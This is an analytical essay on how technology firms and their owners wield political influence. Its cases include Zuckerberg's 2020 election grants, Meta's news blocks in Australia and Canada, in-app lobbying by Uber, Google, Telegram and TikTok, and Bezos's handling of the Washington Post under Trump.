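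Critics argued that Zuckerberg had in effect paid for higher turnout in Democratic strongholds, and a complaint to the FEC alleged that this was his hidden aim. The FEC's commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe that Zuckerberg, Chan or the two nonprofits had broken campaign finance law (*MUR #7854*). They had already voted 6–0 to reject a separate complaint that Facebook made illegal in-kind contributions to help Biden (*MUR #7825*).

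Lal and Thompson's preferred estimate is that a grant raised the Democratic share of the 2020 vote by 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.10, and turnout by 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.13. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. A simpler comparison seems to support the critics, because the Democratic share, measured against earlier elections, was 3.26 points higher in counties with grants than the trend elsewhere would predict. But the parties' support in these counties had been diverging from the rest of the country long before anyone offered a grant. Lal and Thompson therefore gave more weight to unfunded counties whose earlier voting had followed the same path as that of the funded counties.

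The highest of the study's three weighted estimates is that the grants raised the Democratic vote share by 0.36 percentage points. When the researchers removed an effect of that size from every funded county in a simulation, Georgia and Arizona could have gone to Trump, but Biden would still have won Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency. They consider this estimate the least plausible of the three because it assumes that funded and unfunded counties would otherwise have moved identically between 2016 and 2020. Larger grants did not produce larger effects. The researchers also studied Wisconsin separately and found that turnout in the municipalities that took the money was slightly lower than the comparison predicted.

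The small effect is not surprising. Lal and Thompson consider a county that spends its grant on poll workers and cuts the average wait by ten minutes, a large improvement. Earlier research implies that this would raise turnout by about 0.17 points, and some of the additional voters would be Republicans. Offices also bought masks and replacement equipment, which bring out hardly any voters. The study does not rule out that a future donor could have a larger effect by choosing the recipients, or by giving to offices that could not otherwise hold a proper election.

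The political reaction was much larger than any effect on votes. No state had restricted private money for election offices before 2021. By August 2025 at least 29 had done so, according to Tan, Yoder and colleagues (2025), whose employer, the Center for Election Innovation and Research, received some of the 2020 money. Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governorship in most of those states, and only a few of the states appear to have replaced the lost funding. Michigan's voters instead protected private grants in the state constitution in 2022. Many people dislike such grants whatever their effect. That view is reasonable even if the money changed no votes, because election officials who depend on a billionaire's money may want to keep him happy. In *Public Opinion on Private Funding of Public Elections*, Gaines, Gimpel and Reeves (2026) found that arguments for or against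 a ban changed opinions only modestly.

### Blocking news in Australia and Canada

Abroad, Facebook has put pressure on legislatures by withdrawing part of its service. In early 2021 Australia's parliament was considering the bill that Google had fought with its open letter. The bill required both companies to bargain with publishers over payment for news, and if they could not agree, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' offers. On 18 February, after the lower house had passed the bill but before the Senate voted, Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news on its platform.

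The block also removed pages run by health departments, emergency services and charities, days before the country began its COVID-19 vaccinations. Facebook said this was an accident. In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents and testimony from whistleblowers who said the company had made the block too broad on purpose, to gain leverage. Facebook denied the allegation.

Five days after the block began, the government agreed to amend the bill. Before applying the law to a platform, the responsible minister would have to give it a month's notice and consider its existing deals with publishers. Facebook restored news, and parliament passed the amended bill. Publishers at first gained from their deals with Google and Facebook, which Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator that designed the law, put at more than A$200 million a year. But the government never formally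 applied the law to Facebook, so the company never faced arbitration. The block had thus helped to keep Meta's payments voluntary, and in March 2024 the company announced that it would not renew its deals.

Canada did not give way, and its parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023. Geist, a Canadian law professor who had criticised the bill, wrote at the time that Meta had confirmed it would block news, while Google was meeting ministers to look for a compromise. Google later agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta began its block in August 2023 and kept it in place while wildfires forced thousands of people from their homes. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, accused the company of putting profits ahead of people's safety. Geist gives two reasons why the outcome differed from Australia's. Australian ministers could choose which companies their law applied to, while Canada's law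 applied to any company that met its criteria. Meta had also lost interest in news by 2023, so it had less to lose by blocking it.

The main measured effect was on Canadian publishers. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that their engagement on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by 85% after a year and that they had not made up the loss on other platforms. In October 2025 a Meta executive told a parliamentary committee that the company would gladly bring news back if Canada exempted it from paying publishers (Osman, 2025). In January 2026 the government said it had "no intention" of changing the law, according to *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026). A month later an article in the journal Policy Options (2026) argued for repeal and noted that the new prime minister, Mark Carney, had seemed open to revisiting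 the law. By then Meta had gone two and a half years without paying Canadian publishers, but it had not won the repeal or exemption it wanted.

Meta argues that publishers post links voluntarily, gain readers from them, and should not be able to charge Meta for them. A company may normally stop offering something that a new law makes expensive, and the Canadian block can be seen that way. The Australian block is harder to defend this way, because no law yet required Facebook to pay anything. It showed senators what the public might lose if they passed the bill.

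### Trump's suspension and the threats against Zuckerberg

On 7 January 2021, the day after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook and Instagram would suspend Trump at least until Biden took office, saying the risk of letting him post was too great. The Oversight Board, which Facebook created and funds to review its decisions, upheld the suspension that May but objected to its having no fixed length. Facebook then set the suspension at two years, and Trump regained his accounts in February 2023. In July 2024 Meta lifted the special penalties it had set for any further violations by Trump, saying voters should be able to hear from both main candidates on the same basis.

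Meta faced pressure from the Biden administration too. In July 2021 Biden said platforms were "killing people" by letting false claims about vaccines spread. Republican-led states and several social media users sued over officials' contacts with the companies. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced the companies or only tried to persuade them.

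The following month Trump wrote online that as president he would jail election fraudsters for long periods, and he warned "Zuckerbucks", his name for Zuckerberg, to be careful. The FEC had found no reason to believe that the 2020 grants broke campaign finance law, so Trump appears to have threatened Zuckerberg over conduct that was legal at the time.

On 26 August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. He said Biden's officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes, and that he regretted not objecting more openly, AP (2024) reported. He promised to resist such pressure from any administration "in either direction", according to The Hill's *Zuckerberg says Biden officials ‘pressured’ Meta to ‘censor’ content*. He acknowledged that Meta itself had decided to remove the posts. He also said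 Facebook should not have reduced the spread of the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop in 2020. He said he would not repeat the election grants, as he wanted to avoid even appearing to play a role.

*Zucker-Bucks Under Pressure* (Darcy, 2024) interpreted the letter as a surrender to Republicans. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Zuckerberg was mainly protecting Meta, which Jordan had been investigating. The letter did not placate Trump, who treated it as confirmation that the 2020 election had been rigged. In a book published a week later, Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he did anything illegal in 2024.

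### The January 2025 rule changes

After Trump won, Meta's executives moved quickly to repair relations with conservatives, according to *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025). Zuckerberg dined with Trump in Florida, and Meta gave $1 million to his inauguration fund. Joel Kaplan, who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, became Meta's head of global affairs. Dana White, a friend of Trump who runs the mixed martial arts company UFC, joined its board.

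On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopt Community Notes, a feature of X in which users add context to one another's posts. Meta would use automated systems to find only serious violations, such as terrorism and child abuse, and would wait for users to report most others. It would also show people more political posts. It loosened its rules on immigration and gender, allowing users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill.

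Meta had started the fact-checking programme after the 2016 election, when critics blamed Facebook for spreading false stories. Fact-checkers chose claims from material that Meta flagged, investigated them and rated their accuracy. Meta then reduced the reach of posts rated false or misleading and notified people who had shared them, according to PolitiFact, one of the partners. The fact-checkers could not delete posts, and Meta decided the penalty for each rating. If the programme suppressed too much, Meta could have softened the penalties and kept the fact-checks.

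PBS News reported that Meta said the fact-checkers had their own biases and checked too much. Meta had better evidence for its complaint about automated removals, since it estimated that one or two in ten might be mistakes. On Fox News, Kaplan called the changes a return to the company's roots in free expression. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes the changes to fear of retribution from Trump and frustration with the error rates. Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked him on the day of the announcement whether his threats had led to the changes.

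### The settlement and what followed

On 29 January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspension. About $22 million was for his presidential library, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Trump's legal case was weak. He argued that Meta had violated his right to free speech, but the Constitution protects that right only against the government, and private companies can generally choose whom to publish. A federal judge had dismissed his very similar suit against Twitter in 2022. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Trump had brought up the lawsuit at the Florida dinner and signalled that Zuckerberg would have to resolve it before the two could have good relations. The payment was small for Meta, whose profit in 2024 averaged more than $25 million every four hours.

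The payment did not end Meta's most serious legal problem, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lawsuit to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp on the ground that it had bought them to avoid competition. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zuckerberg lobbied Trump for a settlement and eventually offered about $1 billion, but the trial opened in April 2025. A judge rejected the FTC's case that November, and the agency appealed. The administration gave Meta more help abroad. When Zuckerberg announced the new rules, he said he would work with Trump against foreign governments that he accused of censoring American companies. Trump later threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or regulated those companies, and his administration objected to Canada's Online News Act.

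Meta's own figures suggest the new rules had modest effects. It reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta counts only what breaks its rules, so posts that the January changes newly allowed are not in these figures.

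Zuckerberg's promise to resist pressure from any administration was tested in October 2025. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said Facebook had removed a group page about immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted it. She said people were using the page to target the agents. Meta said the group had broken its rules against coordinated harm. That may be true, but Biden's officials had also argued that the posts they complained about were dangerous, and this time Zuckerberg made no public objection. Meta has continued to build ties with Republicans. It set up its own super PACs, and in January 2026 appointed Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser, as its president.

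### Conviction, business or fear

Zuckerberg's public record partly supports the view that he believed in the new rules. In a 2019 speech at Georgetown University he warned against letting technology companies decide what is true, and Facebook exempted politicians' statements from fact-checking. But he kept the fact-checking programme for eight years and ended it 13 days before Trump's inauguration. He could have acted on the same beliefs in 2022 or 2023, when it would have looked much less like a concession to Trump.

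Commercial interest best explains the news blocks, in which Meta avoided paying publishers and took no party's side. It also explains part of the 2025 changes, since moderating less saves money and Trump could help Meta against foreign regulators. It does not explain the election grants, which cost Zuckerberg $400 million and brought Meta no obvious benefit. His most plausible motive for the grants is the one he stated, to help election officials through the pandemic, though he may also have hoped to repair his reputation after criticism of Facebook's role in the 2016 election.

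Fear of the government best explains the timing of the 2025 changes and the settlement. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison and was about to take charge of the agencies that were suing and investigating Meta. Meta's rules have not always suited whoever held power in Washington, since Facebook began fact-checking just after Trump's first victory and suspended him while he was still president. When it suspended him, however, he had only two weeks left in office, and Democrats had just won control of the Senate.

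These motives probably worked together. Zuckerberg seems to have disliked much of the moderation his company did, and Trump's victory made it safer and more useful to stop. Fear and commercial interest are especially hard to separate, because a president can punish an owner by hurting his company. Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta prevented shareholders from forcing him to change the rules, but it did not protect him from political pressure, because anyone who wanted the rules changed needed to threaten only him.

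## Uber, Google, Telegram and TikTok: apps used to fight laws

Meta pressured lawmakers in Australia and Canada by blocking news on its platforms. Other companies have sent users in-app messages asking them to lobby lawmakers. These messages cost almost nothing to send, reach people who ignore political news, and can include a button that calls a legislator's office. Companies have mostly used such messages to oppose laws that would apply to them, with mixed results.

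### The 2012 blackout

Many people welcomed the best-known early campaign of this kind, which opposed two online piracy bills that the US Congress was considering in January 2012. The Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act would have let courts order American companies to stop dealing with foreign sites that infringed copyright. Opponents said the bills would also harm lawful sites.

On 18 January the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles with a black page for 24 hours, and thousands of other sites closed or posted protests. Google stayed online but covered its logo with a black rectangle and linked to a petition, which gathered about seven million signatures. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, said more than 162 million people had seen the black page and eight million had used it to look up their representatives. Congressional leaders postponed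 both bills within two days and never brought them back.

Google had a commercial interest in the outcome, but Wikipedia did not, and its volunteer editors had debated the blackout in public before agreeing to it. The White House had also criticised parts of the bills a few days earlier. *When Viral Advocacy Fails*, published by Techdirt, a technology site that had opposed the bills, stresses that organisers planned the protest over weeks and that the sites explained to users why they should call Congress and what to complain about.

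### Proposition 22 in California

In 2019 California passed a law that made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft and the delivery apps faced having to give their drivers a minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance. The companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot initiative, which is a proposed law that Californians vote on directly. Under it, drivers would remain contractors but receive guaranteed earnings while on a job and some money towards health insurance.

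Five companies spent almost $200 million on the campaign, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. CalMatters later put the total at $224 million, in a headline listed by GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*. The other side, mostly trade unions, had about a tenth as much.

The companies also campaigned through their apps. Vice reported that Uber's customers in California had to click past a warning before ordering a ride, which said their price "could increase by 25-100%" without the measure. Drivers saw a box headed "Prop 22 is progress" and had to press either "Yes on Prop 22" or "Okay". As ballots went out to 21 million voters in October, Uber sent an alert asking people to vote early. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2020) that the app was helping drivers "share their voice with millions of riders in California". The newspaper noted that such notifications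 do not legally count as paid campaign advertisements. The published spending totals therefore probably leave out much of the notifications' value.

A group of drivers sued Uber in October, calling the messages illegal political coercion. They feared the company would retaliate against anyone who did not signal support, and Uber could presumably see which button each driver had pressed. Uber called the suit "absurd" (Engadget, *California Uber drivers sue company over Prop 22 app notifications*). Less than a week before the vote, Judge Richard Ulmer refused to intervene. His main reason, Courthouse News reported, was that the drivers had waited too long, since the messages had begun in August. He also objected that the drivers were asking him to restrict Uber's freedom of speech (Hawkins, 2020, *Uber can continue to push pro-Prop 22 messages at drivers*). He did not decide whether a company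 may ask such questions of people whose income it controls.

Proposition 22 passed with about 59% of the vote. A University of California, Berkeley poll in September had found 39% in favour, 36% against and the rest undecided, so the campaign may well have persuaded many people. Nobody separated the effect of the app messages from that of the television advertising or voters' own wish for cheap rides.

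The companies then had to defend the new law in court. A trial judge struck it down in 2021. An appeals court restored most of it but removed provisions that defined what counted as an amendment and so limited what the legislature could change later, according to JD Supra. The California Supreme Court upheld the rest in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024). The challengers had argued that only the legislature could make laws about compensation for injured workers, and the court held that voters could too. The lead challenger was Hector Castellanos, a driver who had described the "Yes on Prop 22" box to KQED four years earlier.

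### Google and Telegram in Brazil

The companies met a far more forceful response in Brazil. Bill 2630, which was before the lower house, would have made large platforms responsible for combating criminal content such as racism, child abuse and attacks on democracy, with penalties from fines to suspension. Both supporters and opponents called it the Fake News Bill. An early version would also have required payment for journalism shared on social networks, so Google's financial stake was partly the same as in Australia.

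On 1 May 2023, the day before the house planned to vote on the bill, Google put a link on its Brazilian home page warning that the bill could increase confusion about what was true or false in the country. According to IHU (2023), about 97% of Brazil's 160 million internet users use that page, though this is its usual audience, not a count of people who saw the link. Google also put a banner in YouTube Studio, where people manage their channels, announcing a "negative impact for creators". In MPF (2023), Brazil's federal prosecutors describe the banner and ask Google to explain it.

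A more serious allegation concerned search results. Researchers at NetLab, a group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that searches for the bill favoured Google's own criticism of it, even when the user had no search history. One of them said it "seemed" that Google had weighted the results to make itself more prominent. Google denied manipulating them, The Jakarta Post (2023) reported. Advertising may partly explain the finding. SOMO's *Brazil*, a report by a Dutch research group critical of large companies, says that Google had placed its own advertisement above the results. Secretly changing the ranking would be much worse than openly advertising, but outsiders could not tell whether Google had done so.

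On 2 May the justice ministry's consumer agency issued an emergency order against Google (Senacon, 2023). The agency accepted that private companies have a right to speak about laws that affect them, but objected that Google had not marked the home-page link as its own publicity and that consumers could not check whether it had interfered with the search results. It told Google to label such material, to disclose any interference, and to publish a counter-message about its commercial interest within two hours. Google would be fined one million reais (about $200,000 at the time) for each hour it failed to comply.

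Google removed the link that day. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge who was running an inquiry into disinformation, ordered the heads of Google, Meta and two other companies to give statements to the police, according to iNFOnews. The competition authority also opened an inquiry into Google and Meta (CADE, 2023).

The same evening, the speaker of the house postponed the vote because the bill did not have enough support. Google's notice may not have been the cause, because the opposition was already large. *Big Tech positioning boosts favorable participation to the Fake News Bill*, by researchers at FGV, a Brazilian university, tracked the argument on Facebook from 25 April to 2 May. The right had dominated it, and Google's notice provoked a burst of posts from the left in favour of the bill. At the end of the period, the government's side was still getting about 91% fewer interactions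 than the right. Facebook posts are a poor guide to votes in a legislature, but these give no sign that Google's notice turned people against the bill.

Telegram, a messaging app, joined in a week later, after the vote had been called off. On 9 May it wrote to users: "Brazil is about to pass a law that will end free speech." It called the bill one of the most dangerous ever considered in the country, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Telegram calls Brazil disinformation law ‘attack on democracy’* (2023), and gave out a page with contact numbers for every member of Congress. The Brazilian Report's *Telegram moves against Fake News Bill* disputes the central claim, saying the bill gave no official body the power to censor content. It also says Telegram posted the message on its official Brazilian channel, while the court order, Supremo Tribunal Federal's *INQ 4781 / DF* (2023), relies on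 a newspaper report that the message went to all of the company's users.

Moraes gave Telegram one hour to delete the message. He also ordered it to send users a second message saying that the first had been "flagrant and illicit disinformation". If the company refused, he would suspend the app nationwide for 72 hours and fine it 500,000 reais an hour. Telegram complied about an hour after the order, according to Brazil Reports' *To avoid being blocked in Brazil, Telegram deletes message*. Some supporters of regulation thought he had gone too far. JOTA (2023), an article by Brazilian scholars, argued that a suspension would have cut off millions of people who had done nothing illegal, and that the order undermined the government's attempt to make platforms more accountable.

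The federal police concluded in early 2024 that Google and Telegram had abused their economic power, but the prosecutor-general saw no grounds for charges, and Moraes closed the criminal inquiry that June. The speaker abandoned the bill in April 2024, saying it had no chance of passing, and set up a working group to start again.

Two years after the companies escaped the bill, Brazil had imposed some comparable duties on them by other means. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that platforms could be liable for many kinds of illegal posts if they failed to act on a complaint. Previously, they could not be held liable until a court ordered a removal. In September 2025 Brazil adopted a law to protect children online, which took effect the following March. The broadest duties came from the court, and the companies had no way to lobby judges through an app.

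### TikTok and the US Congress

TikTok's March 2024 campaign clearly failed. Congress was considering a bill that would remove the app from US app stores unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The bill's supporters feared that China's government could make ByteDance hand over Americans' data or change what they saw on the app.

On 7 March, the day a House committee was to vote, TikTok users opened the app to a message headed "Stop a TikTok shutdown". It urged them to call their representatives and tell them to vote no, and asked for their location to find the right number. TikTok then had about 170 million US users by its own count. Techdirt says all of them got the message, while the bill's sponsors said the number was unknown. Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024) reported that calls flooded congressional offices and that the committee approved the bill 50 to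 0 the same day. TikTok sent more alerts before the full House voted on 13 March. The House passed the bill 352 to 65, and TikTok then asked users to call their senators, according to NTD's *TikTok Urges Users to Call Congress After House Passes Bill*. The bill became law in April.

Fortune (2024) suggested within a day of the first alert that the campaign might do more harm than good. It risked backfiring because members of Congress worried that a company under foreign control could mobilise Americans at will, and TikTok had just mobilised them. In *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024), the sponsors called the alert an attempt to intimidate members. Four days later, a letter to TikTok's chief executive (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024) accused the company of acting on behalf of the Chinese Communist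 Party. TikTok needed no instructions from Beijing to fight for its own survival, and an American company in its position would probably have done something similar, but lawmakers could find the alert unsettling even if they didn't believe the accusation.

Techdirt's more mundane explanation for the failure is that TikTok had not prepared its callers to explain what they were calling about. Nobody knows how many votes the calls changed. The bill might have passed unanimously without them, since it had sponsors from both parties and committee members heard a classified briefing before they voted.

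The sponsors also complained that TikTok had called their bill a "total ban" even though the bill allowed a sale. TikTok answered that it could not complete a sale in the time allowed and that China might forbid one. So "ban" arguably described the likely result, but it was misleading about the bill's text.

The deadline fell on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump's second inauguration. The outgoing Biden administration said enforcement would have to fall to the next one. The companies that hosted and distributed TikTok faced enormous fines, and TikTok replied that the administration's statement did not sufficiently protect them. It shut down in the United States late on 18 January. Users saw a message about the new law, printed in full by Common Dreams, that included the line "We are fortunate that President Trump has indicated that he will work with us". Service returned after 12 to 14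 hours with a second message that credited "President Trump's efforts", according to Good Morning America.

Trump was still a private citizen at that point, but he had promised to delay the law. On 20 January he told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, as Fortune (2025) reported. He extended the delay several times, until a group of mostly non-Chinese investors took over the US business in January 2026.

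During the 2024 campaign, Trump had already dropped his earlier wish to ban TikTok, so the messages did not win him over. They gave him the credit in front of a very large and mostly young audience. No one has measured whether this improved users' opinion of him, but he evidently expected it to. In October 2025 he told young people on TikTok, "You owe me big" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's message to 'the young people of TikTok' and Gen Z*).

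### Durov's messages to Romania and Spain

TikTok's managers answered to ByteDance, but Pavel Durov, the Russian-born founder of Telegram, is his company's sole owner and writes to its users in his own name. In May 2025 he wrote to them about an election rather than a law.

Romania was repeating its presidential election because its constitutional court had cancelled the first vote over alleged Russian interference. At about 5 p.m. on 18 May, while the polls were still open, Durov wrote that a Western European government had asked Telegram to "silence conservative voices in Romania" and that he had "flatly refused". He used a baguette emoji to indicate France and soon named French intelligence, according to Meduza (2025). In *Alegerile, sub avalanșa dezinformării și manipulării online*, written for a Romanian defence ministry website, Luca (2025) says the message went to every Telegram user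 in the country, and that the company had previously sent such notices only about security problems. The Moscow Times (2025) says only that he wrote it on Telegram.

France denied the accusation. Its foreign intelligence service said it had contacted Durov only about terrorism and child abuse material. Durov published no documents to support his account. He also had a grievance, since French police had arrested him in August 2024 and he was still under investigation over crimes committed on Telegram, but this doesn't prove that he invented the request.

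The Kyiv Independent reported that the pro-European candidate, Nicușor Dan, beat the hard-right George Simion by seven percentage points. Simion then cited Durov's claim when he asked the constitutional court to annul the result, but the court refused. No Romanian authority is known to have penalised Telegram.

Durov's message to all Telegram users in Spain on 4 February 2026 was closer to the earlier campaigns. The day before, the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, had announced plans to ban children under 16 from social media, require age checks, and make executives legally responsible for what their platforms did. Durov wrote that the government was "pushing dangerous new regulations that threaten your internet freedoms". He argued that platforms would have to collect data on every user to identify the children (Laing, 2026, *Telegram’s Durov says proposed Spanish social media restrictions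 seek to censor critics*). Privacy groups with no stake in Telegram raise the same objection to age checks. His claim that the measures were steps towards "total control" was much harder to support, because the government had not yet said how it would check ages.

Sánchez used the message to argue for his plan. He asked whether Spaniards wanted a society in which a "techno-oligarch" could reach into millions of phones to tell people lies (Iniguez De Onzono, 2026, *Spain's Prime Minister hits back at Telegram founder Pavel Durov over 'lies'*). His government complained of Durov's "unrestricted control of the app" and said nothing like it had happened in Spain before (Gamereactor, *Spain rebukes Telegram founder over his mass message against social media ban*). Unlike Brazil, Spain did not order Telegram to delete anything.

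By the autumn the age limit was part of a wider bill on children's safety online. *La ley que prohibiría las redes sociales a menores de 16 años* (Santos, 2026) reports that the bill would also require platforms to show Spain's competition regulator that they did not use addictive designs. A congressional working group was still drafting the final text at the end of September, according to *La ponencia de la ley de menores en entornos digitales* (Europa Press, 2026). Durov had not stopped the plan by then, but it was not yet law.

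### The companies' right to speak

The companies argue that anyone may oppose a law that would affect them, and that users deserve to know how a service they rely on might change. This is a good defence, since US courts protect companies' political speech, newspapers have long campaigned against laws on the press, and even the Brazilian agency that threatened Google with hourly fines accepted the principle.

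Google used its home page to oppose a bill in both 2012 and 2023, so people who cheered the first time and were outraged the second need some other reason for the difference. They may have accepted the 2012 protest because Wikipedia, which is run by volunteers, led it, so it clearly wasn't one firm's lobbying. They could also point to differences between the bills, but then they are really objecting to Google's opinion of the 2023 bill.

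People of any political view could object to some of these messages. A driver who has to answer a political question before starting work cannot skip it the way a reader can skip a page. Google's users can guess who put a link on its home page, but they cannot tell whether the company has altered the search results for political ends. A company's opponents also cannot reply in the same place, since the sponsors of the Brazilian bill, for example, had no list of Telegram users to write to when Telegram told Brazilians that free speech was about to end.

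The Brazilian consumer agency's demands for labels and for disclosure of any change to the ranking would address much of this without silencing anyone. Moraes's order is harder to justify, because he punished a debatable prediction about a bill as if it were a false statement of fact and made the company send users the court's opinion of that prediction. The threat to shut down the app also lent some support to Telegram's warning about censorship, which had looked exaggerated until then.

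### Why some campaigns succeeded

Proposition 22 is the clearest win, and the only one of these laws that the people who received the messages could vote on. Riders could vote for what they thought would be lower fares without having to persuade anyone else. The companies had also written the measure and outspent their opponents about ten to one, so they might have won without the app messages.

When the decision is up to legislators, these messages seem to work if the bill is already in trouble, because a flood of calls gives hesitant members a reason to wait. The US copyright bills had lost the White House's full support by the time of the blackout, and Brazil's bill was short of votes. In March 2024, few House members were hesitant about the TikTok bill, and the calls gave them another reason to pass it. Sánchez could point to Durov's message as proof that platform owners had too much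 power. The heads of TikTok and Telegram were also easy to present as interfering foreigners, which was not true of Uber in California or Wikipedia in Washington.

Companies that use their apps to fight laws often gain only a delay. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit Uber's growth, and Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed long waits or no cars. The city dropped the plan within days but imposed a limit in 2018. In Brazil, the platforms gained about two years. But a delay can be very valuable to a growing business, and the attempt costs very little. No company in these cases is known to have paid a fine for its messages, even in Brazil.

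TikTok failed to get a delay from Congress but later got one from Trump. In March 2024, it sent alerts asking users to pressure hundreds of politicians, who resented it. Its messages to users in January 2025 didn't ask them to do anything, and praised Trump, who alone could decide not to enforce the law.

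## Media owned by Jeff Bezos and the Ellisons under government pressure

A president who dislikes a news organisation can pressure it through its owner's other companies. Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post*, but most of his fortune is in Amazon, and he also owns the rocket company Blue Origin. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, has financed his son David's purchases of the owners of CBS News and CNN. Oracle sells computing power to the federal government and AI companies, including OpenAI. All these businesses need federal contracts or approvals worth far more than a newsroom earns.

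### Bezos's first decade at the *Post*

Bezos bought the *Post* in 2013 for $250 million. Martin Baron, its executive editor until 2021, has said that Bezos never interfered in its coverage, even of Amazon. Staying out took some resolve during Trump's first term, when Trump called the paper the "Amazon Washington Post." The *Post* reported in 2018 that Trump had also personally pressed the postmaster general to double the rates Amazon paid for deliveries, but she resisted.

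In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion to Microsoft, although Amazon had been the favourite. Amazon sued, alleging that Trump had interfered because he saw Bezos, the owner of the *Post*, as a political enemy. The Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence that the officials who chose Microsoft had come under pressure, but the White House limited what witnesses could say about their contacts with it. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and later divided a replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nobody has established that Amazon lost the contract because of the paper's reporting, but Amazon's own lawyers had argued that it did. By 2024 Bezos therefore had good reason to think that owning the *Post* under a second Trump presidency could cost him money.

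### The withdrawn endorsement

On 25 October 2024, 11 days before the election, the *Post*'s publisher, William Lewis, announced that the paper would no longer endorse presidential candidates. Its editorial staff had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. The *Post*'s reporters wrote that the decision was Bezos's, and Baron called it cowardice. Within days, about 250,000 people, roughly a tenth of the paper's digital subscribers, had cancelled.

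Blue Origin executives met Trump on the day of the announcement. Bezos wrote in the *Post* three days later that he had not known about the meeting beforehand and that there was no quid pro quo. He argued that endorsements do not decide elections, and that they make newspapers look biased at a time when few Americans trust the press. He regretted the timing, which he blamed on poor planning, and admitted that "when it comes to the appearance of conflict" he was not an ideal owner.

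Bezos was probably right that a *Post* endorsement would have changed few votes. The economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found that endorsements sway readers mainly when they come as a surprise, and the *Post* had not endorsed a Republican for president in decades. But his reasons don't explain why he ended endorsements just before the election. He could have done so in 2023, or straight after the election, without seeming to do either candidate a favour.

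Bezos's fear for his companies better explains why he blocked the endorsement. The government buys cloud services from Amazon, and the Federal Trade Commission had been suing the company since 2023, alleging that it was an illegal monopoly. Blue Origin had a $3.4 billion NASA contract to build a moon lander and was competing with SpaceX for military launches while Musk was backing Trump. There is no public evidence that anyone in Trump's campaign asked Bezos to block the endorsement, but nobody needed to, because Bezos knew what had happened to Amazon in Trump's first term.

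### The opinion pages and the cuts

In February 2025 Bezos announced that the opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" every day and leave opposing views to other publications. He said that readers could now find a full range of opinion on the internet. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned, and NPR reported that another 75,000 digital subscribers cancelled within two days.

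Newspaper owners have always set editorial lines, and Bezos at least announced his openly. The new line doesn't simply serve Trump, since a commitment to free markets conflicts with his tariffs, which the *Post*'s editorials have opposed. It fits Bezos's own interests better. Noah (2026), in *Jeff Bezos’s Washington Post Is Obsessed With Union-Bashing*, argues that the paper consistently sides with its owner's finances, particularly against organised labour. In October 2025 NPR found that the paper had published three editorials in two weeks on subjects in which Bezos or Amazon had a stake, without disclosing that stake. One defended Trump's new White House ballroom, which Amazon had helped to pay for. But a sincere believer in free markets would also write many of the same editorials.

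The new policy did not cover the news pages, and reporters have kept publishing stories that embarrass the government. In January 2026 FBI agents investigating a leak searched the home of a *Post* reporter, Hannah Natanson, and the paper went to court to recover her devices. The following month the *Post* laid off about a third of its staff, closed its sports section and cut back its foreign coverage. Lewis left days later.

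The Washington Post had reportedly lost about $100 million in 2024, so it had a commercial reason to cut costs. Bezos's decisions had also added to its losses. If the 325,000 subscribers who cancelled were each paying $100 a year, the paper lost more than $30 million in annual revenue, less whatever it recovered from returning or new subscribers. Bezos, who is worth more than $200 billion, could have covered the losses indefinitely.

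The argument over Bezos's ownership of the *Post* has continued. In August 2026, according to Bode, Masnick and Cushing of the site Techdirt, the paper had to rehire Karen Attiah, a columnist it had fired over social media posts after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In October Bob Woodward, who helped to expose the Watergate scandal for the *Post* in the 1970s, criticised Bezos in a memoir, which Osnos (2026) describes in *Extra! A Reckoning at the Washington Post*. The headline of Kimmins (2026), *Washington Post Legend Tears Into Bezos for Bowing to Trump*, summarises the complaint.

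A conservative blog relayed a report that Bezos also told Trump the Washington Post was his "worst investment" (LaChance, 2026, *Jeff Bezos Reportedly Told Trump the Washington Post was His 'Worst Investment'*). If he did, he may have meant it, or he may have been telling Trump, who hates the paper, what Trump wanted to hear.

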